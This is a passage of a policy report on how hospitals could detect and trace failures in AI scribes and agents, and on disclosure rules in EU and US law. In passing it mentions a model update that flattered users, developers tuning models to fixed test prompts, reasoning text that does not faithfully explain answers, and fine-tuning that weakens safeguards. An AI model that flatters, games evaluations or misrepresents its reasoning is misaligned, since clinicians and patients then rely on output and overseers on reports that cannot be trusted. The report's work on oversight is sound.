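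The calculation assumes that the two sides find failures independently. Each would therefore have to date and seal its entries before hearing from the other, since a customer's complaint could otherwise put the same failure on both lists. Even then, both sides would tend to find the obvious failures and miss the subtle ones, which would make the estimated total too low. Researchers could reduce this problem by calculating separately for each kind of failure. Separate results would also be more useful than naming one side the better detector overall, because developers might well catch most version changes while hospitals catch most errors with local drug names.

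## What deployers would need to see

When a hospital finds that its notes have become worse, one of its suppliers often already knows why. The integrator may have rewritten a prompt, or the developer may have pointed an alias at a new version. The table lists the information that would help a deployer with each of the six kinds of failure. "Now" means at least some deployers can already get it. "Possible" means suppliers could provide it with existing technology but seldom do. "No disclosure" means the deployer has to find it out for itself, however open its suppliers are.

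| Failure | To notice it | To recognize it | To attribute it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single wrong output | The recording or transcript (now, if the hospital keeps it) | A careful reader who knows the case (no disclosure) | A log of every stage from audio to note (possible) |
| Poor performance on local cases | Error counts on the hospital's own cases (no disclosure) | Error rates at similar sites (possible) | Test results by language and patient group (possible) |
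| Change of version | A dated notice (now, for some API customers) | Old and new versions to compare (now, where snapshots exist) | The version number on every output (now, for some API customers) |
| Serving fault | Results of tests on the live servers (possible) | News that other customers have the same trouble (possible) | The host's record of which server handled each request (possible) |
| Rare error shared by all users | An alert that another customer has reported it (possible) | A list of known failures, with examples (possible) | The model and version behind each report (possible) |
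| Behavior that looks normal in any one output | Totals over many outputs (now) | What was really true of the patients (no disclosure) | The training data and what the training rewarded (possible, but usually secret) |

The last step is reporting, which has much the same requirements for any failure. The deployer needs someone who will receive the report and a version number to include in it.

All the entries marked "no disclosure" concern noticing or recognizing a failure. Suppliers know or could record everything in the last column, so more openness would help most with attribution. Its effect on the number of failures reported would therefore be limited. In the earlier invented example, staff traced 30% of the failures they recognized to the model, and 12 failures in 1,000 were reported. If perfect records raised the 30% to 90%, the number of reports would rise to 36, but people would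 still miss or misjudge 800 of the failures before attribution began.

### Versions, logs and alerts

A dated notice helps even a hospital that can't refuse an update, because staff then know which notes to compare. By the earlier estimate, a hospital that knows the date needs about 330 notes from before the update and 330 from after it to detect a rise in omissions from 18% to 27%. If the update could have come in any of 52 weeks, the hospital has to test 52 possible dates, and it would need up to about 730 notes from each period to keep its overall risk of a false alarm at 5%.

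None of the developers that Abraham and Bucknall scored lets customers confirm that they are getting the version the developer tested. If customers could confirm this, an integrator could rely on the developer's results for general abilities and spend its own time testing the model on clinic notes.

For an ordinary AI scribe, a full log would contain the audio, the transcript, every prompt, the draft and the signed note. An AI agent's log would also need to record its actions. Suppose an agent that books follow-up appointments sends a patient to the wrong clinic. Its final message, "appointment booked", looks fine. A record of its tool calls (its requests to other software and the responses) would show whether the agent looked up the wrong patient or the booking system returned the wrong clinic.

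Some models also write out their reasoning before they answer. If an AI scribe omits a patient's allergy from a note and its reasoning includes a remark that the allergy is already on file, the hospital can find a likely reason for the omission in a minute, when testing might take weeks. But some developers hide or summarize this text. Even the full text isn't always a faithful account of how the model reached its answer, so a hospital should treat it as a lead to check.

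Alerts matter most for rare errors. In the earlier example, a scribe swaps two drugs once in 50,000 notes, and doctors at a hundred hospitals recognize about eight swaps a year. If they report all eight and the integrator passes each report on, the first alert would go out after about six and a half weeks on average. Every hospital could then search its own notes for the swap. A hospital without alerts would wait about twelve and a half years on average to recognize its first case. Even if doctors reported only one in ten of the swaps they recognized, the first alert would go out after about 15 months on average.

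Developers publish some known weaknesses in model cards, which describe a model's intended uses and limits. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) notes that adoption of these cards is uneven. A developer also can't list a failure it hasn't found. OpenAI had no test for flattery when it updated GPT-4o, so it could have told customers only that the model had changed.

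### What developers must tell integrators in Europe

Article 53(1)(b) of the EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to keep up-to-date documentation and give it to companies that intend to build the models into their own systems. The documentation must give those companies a good understanding of the model's capabilities and limitations and help them meet their legal duties. Annex XII lists the minimum contents, which include the model's intended tasks, its acceptable-use policy, its release date and architecture, the form and maximum size of its inputs and outputs, and the type and origin of its training data.

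An integrator needs most of the information listed in Annex XII of the EU AI Act to build a product, but little of it would help anyone find a failure later. Annex XII doesn't require test results, a list of known faults or a record of which version the developer served on a given day. Developers must keep the documentation up to date, which could help with version changes, but the Act sets no deadline for updates. A developer could also add a filter that removes drug doses without changing anything on the Annex XII list.

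The Code of Practice puts these requirements into a standard form that separates the items meant for integrators from those meant only for the authorities. Developers that sign the Code also agree to give integrators further information on request, normally within 14 days, if they need it to understand the model or comply with the Act. This commitment may be the most useful part for attribution, because an integrator whose notes got worse in March could ask whether the model changed that month. However, a developer might argue that the question goes beyond "capabilities and limitations".

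A hospital has no such right, because Article 53 protects companies that build AI systems, not those that only use them. For high-risk systems, Article 13 will require the integrator to give deployers instructions that cover accuracy, known risks and how to collect logs. But Article 13 is in Chapter III, so the 2026 amendments postponed it too.

### What developers publish voluntarily

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 AI developers from 0 to 100 on how much information they make public. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Developers disclosed least about their training data, the computing power they used, and how people use their models after release, and the effects of that use. They published many test results, but often with too little detail for outsiders to repeat the tests.

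Part of the fall may come from changes to the index. The 2025 edition revised the criteria, adding some on usage data and monitoring, and scored some companies for the first time. But some developers also stopped disclosing information. AI21 Labs, for example, published its training compute and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025. Among developers scored in both years, Meta lost 29 points and Mistral lost 37.

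IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. The three top scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to businesses, so business customers may be asking for information and getting it. IBM's score is also strong evidence that a company can be this open and still sell models. But Wan and colleagues don't expect market forces to improve many of the weakest areas.

### The US rule on predictive tools

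Until recently, US hospitals could get some of this information under a federal rule. From January 2025, certified health-record software that offered a predictive tool, such as a sepsis alert, had to give users 31 "source attributes" about it. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) explains that these cover who built and funded the tool, its intended use, known risks, training data, performance and monitoring plans. According to HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024), users had to be able to open, from within the software, a plain-language description that included the uses the tool was not meant for.

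On 26 October 2026, the federal health technology office, ONC, finalized the repeal of both this requirement and developers' duty to manage the tools' risks. GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services* gives the new rule's main effective date as 28 December 2026. ONC had proposed to remove 34 of its 60 certification criteria, according to Reed Smith's *HTI-5 Proposal Signals Health IT Deregulation and FHIR-First Interoperability*. It removed only 14, but still dropped the AI disclosures.

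ONC justified the repeal by saying that clinicians rarely opened the disclosures, that compliance costs discouraged investment, and that algorithm safety was a matter for the FDA and the federal nondiscrimination rule. Most public comments opposed it. Some replied that the disclosures' real readers were the hospital staff who buy AI tools and check their safety.

The commenters have the better argument about detecting failures. Someone who measures a sepsis model's AUROC at 0.63 needs the developer's own figure to know whether the tool is falling short, even if a doctor on a night shift has no use for validation data. When ONC proposed the change, it also cited a lack of demonstrated clinical utility. That lack isn't surprising for a requirement less than a year old, but the requirement's supporters would have a stronger case if they could name hospitals that had used the disclosures to catch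 a failure. The rule was also about predictive tools and may never have covered most AI scribes.

### A confidential file at the FDA

The FDA's discussion paper raises a different possibility, a "Foundation Model Device Master File". A developer could voluntarily send the agency confidential information about its model. With the developer's permission, a company seeking approval for a device built on that model could refer to the file without seeing it. Morrison Foerster's *4 Questions About the FDA's Approach to Generative AI* (2026) compares this to how the FDA handles gel capsules. A capsule maker may not want to reveal its ingredients to the drug company that uses the capsules, but the FDA has to know them to assess the drug.

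Hall Render lists what a file might contain: the model's architecture, the origin of its training data, known limitations and failure modes, results on health care benchmarks and for particular patient groups, commitments about updates, and whether audit logs are available. A hospital would find much of this useful, but the file would go to the FDA. Submitting it would not authorize the model for any medical use, as Applied Clinical Trials' *FDA Seeks Public Input on Regulatory Framework for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes.

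The file might still help hospitals indirectly. An FDA reviewer who saw that a model often left out drug doses could ask every device maker that uses the model to test for this failure. But the FDA would consult the file mainly when it reviewed a device, and many failures appear later. For drugs, federal rules require the holder of a master file to notify the companies that rely on it before making a change. A similar rule for models might help device makers more than the file itself, because they could test their products before the change took effect.

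| Information | Article 53 and Annex XII | US source attributes | FDA master file (an idea so far) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives it | Integrators | Users of the software, until 28 December 2026 | The FDA |
| Versions and changes | Release date; updates with no deadline | Release and revision dates | Commitments about updates |
| Test results | Not required | Yes | Yes, including for groups of patients |
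| Known failures | General limitations | Known risks and limits | Limitations and failure modes |
| Logs | No | No | Whether audit logs are available |
| Alerts about other customers' faults | No | No | No |

### When a developer should announce a change

Laws often require a company to act after a "material" or "substantial" change without defining either word. The European Commission has suggested using a computing-power threshold to decide when a modification is substantial, but Abraham and Bucknall point out that the threshold applies mainly to further training. A new system prompt takes almost no computing power but can change every answer. Abraham and Bucknall therefore propose three triggers for disclosure.

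A *capability trigger* would require the developer to evaluate a model again in full when its benchmark scores or refusals shift past a set threshold, or when it gains a dangerous ability. A *drift trigger* would require the developer to update the model's documentation when its answers to a large, fixed set of prompts change by more than a set amount while its name stays the same, for example because it follows a required format less often. A *component trigger* would require the developer to log and disclose, within a fixed period, any change to the surrounding system, such as the system prompt, a filter, the routing or the limit on reasoning.

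The component trigger would probably have helped with Anthropic's serving faults. If customers had seen a dated log entry for the routing change of 29 August 2025, they might have linked it to their complaints before Anthropic did. But two of the three faults were accidental, so Anthropic could not have logged them until it discovered them.

GPT-4o's flattery would have been harder to catch. The update did well on OpenAI's usual tests, so it might not have set off the capability trigger. The drift trigger would have worked only if the fixed prompts included some in which the user was wrong or needed discouraging. Abraham and Bucknall warn that developers may tune their models to the fixed prompts while behavior on other prompts drifts. Changing the prompts regularly or keeping some secret would reduce this problem, though not remove it. Abraham and Bucknall offer their thresholds only as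 illustrations, and somebody would have to decide how much drift matters.

They pair the triggers with a safe harbor that would legally protect people who benchmark models in good faith for governance, auditing or academic research. To qualify, testers might have to publish their methods, have no commercial aim and notify the developer within a set period. A university hospital testing AI scribes for a pool of hospitals would probably be covered. An integrator comparing two models before choosing one might not be, because its aim is commercial. Yet the integrator is often the only downstream party that can run the tests. The protection would also have to bind companies that host models, such as Together AI, whose terms prohibit "competitive analysis or benchmarking".

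### Open-weight models

A deployer that runs an open-weight model on its own computers already has much of what the first table lists. Because it has its own copy of the weights, it can keep one version for as long as it likes, log everything and run last year's transcripts through last year's model. If omissions rise while the model's files stay the same, the deployer can rule out a change in the weights as the cause. It can do this without sending patients' words to another company.

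But open-weight releases seldom include the training data. A hospital that suspected its AI scribe of inflating diagnoses could examine the model's internals, but couldn't search for the documents that had taught it to do so. In the experiment on hidden objectives, the teams that succeeded had both the weights and the data. The deployer also has to host the model itself, so it must find any serving faults, a task that took Anthropic's engineers weeks.

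Once a developer releases a model's weights, it can no longer see how people use the model. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that a host can fix a closed model for every customer, whereas a fix to an open-weight model reaches only those who choose to install it. Further training on a deployer's own data can also weaken a model's safeguards, even when the data are harmless. The framework, from the AI safety organization Concordia AI and the model developer Z.AI, is mostly about dangerous misuse, but the loss of visibility matters just as much when a model omits a patient's allergy.

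EU law also gives integrators less help with free and open-source models. Article 53 exempts developers of these models from the documentation duty, unless the model has systemic risk.

Open weights therefore make it easier to explain a change at one hospital but harder to find a rare error that many hospitals share, unless the hospitals pool their reports. Pooling would be simpler than it is for today's scribes, because each hospital could attach a hash of its model's files to every report, and reports with the same hash would come from exactly the same weights.

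### Secrets, security, privacy and unread notices

Developers have good reasons to keep some information private. A competitor could learn a lot from a description of their training data, and Article 53 protects trade secrets. But a hospital trying to explain a rise in omissions mostly needs to know which version it was using, when that version changed and which faults other customers have reported. None of this reveals how the developer built the model. A list of known faults could cost the developer sales or help someone sue it, but neither risk makes the list a trade secret. For training data, a file that only a regulator can read seems a reasonable compromise.

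The security objection is stronger. If a developer describes exactly how it changed a filter, people who want to get around the filter will read the description. The developer could instead announce the date of the change and the kinds of request affected, and withhold the details. For example, "We have made the model more cautious about drug doses" would be enough to prompt an integrator to check its discharge summaries, but "Safety improvements" would be too vague.

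Privacy is mainly a problem for logs. The hospital can keep the full logs and send the integrator only the cases it wants investigated. An alert to other hospitals needs to mention the swapped drugs but not the patient. Keeping logs for longer increases the harm if someone steals them, which is another reason to keep only a random sample of visits.

ONC's point about disclosures that nobody opens applies to notices too. Suppose a hospital uses 40 AI tools and each sends one notice a month. At 15 minutes each, someone would spend 120 hours a year reading 480 notices, most of them irrelevant. If notices came in a standard format, though, software could rerun the hospital's fixed test set whenever one arrived and alert someone only if the results got worse. A 1% false alarm rate would mean about five needless reviews a year. Eight of the nine developers that Abraham and Bucknall scored keep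 public release notes, but only two publish them in a form that software can easily read, and only two explicitly flag changes that affect safety.

### What a contract can secure

The federal disclosures are about to end, so US hospitals will have to ask for this information themselves. Nonalgorithmic suggests writing the 31 attributes into the purchase contract and requiring them again with every model update. Hall Render advises organizations that depend on another company's model to review their controls over versions, audit rights, update notices and incident response. For a scribe, a hospital could ask for a version number on every note, two weeks' warning of any planned change to the model or prompts, and the right to run its own tests and share the results with other hospitals.

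It should also ask for the first draft and the signed note from every visit. At Davis, the scribe's maker could supply figures on doctors' edits for only about one note in eight. A Medicare pilot called WISeR, which uses AI companies to help decide in advance whether to pay for certain treatments, shows how much can be learned from such a record. Nonalgorithmic describes government records that the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, obtained through a lawsuit. In Texas, the AI approved 62% of requests, and the figure rose to 84% after clinicians reviewed the cases, so they reversed more than half of the decisions in which the AI had withheld approval. Discovering this took only the AI's answer and the final decision for each case, without access to the model's weights.

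A contract binds only the companies that sign it. An integrator can promise to pass on every notice it receives, but it will receive none if the developer changes a model silently. The hospital should therefore ask the integrator to use pinned snapshots where the developer offers them, and to seek matching terms from the developer and the cloud host. An integrator with 300 health systems as customers has far more bargaining power with a developer than any one of those systems.

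Small hospitals have the least bargaining power and also check their AI the least. They could bargain as a group or copy the terms that a large hospital system has already negotiated. A group could also insist that the vendor alert every member when one reports a fault, which a small hospital would struggle to get on its own.
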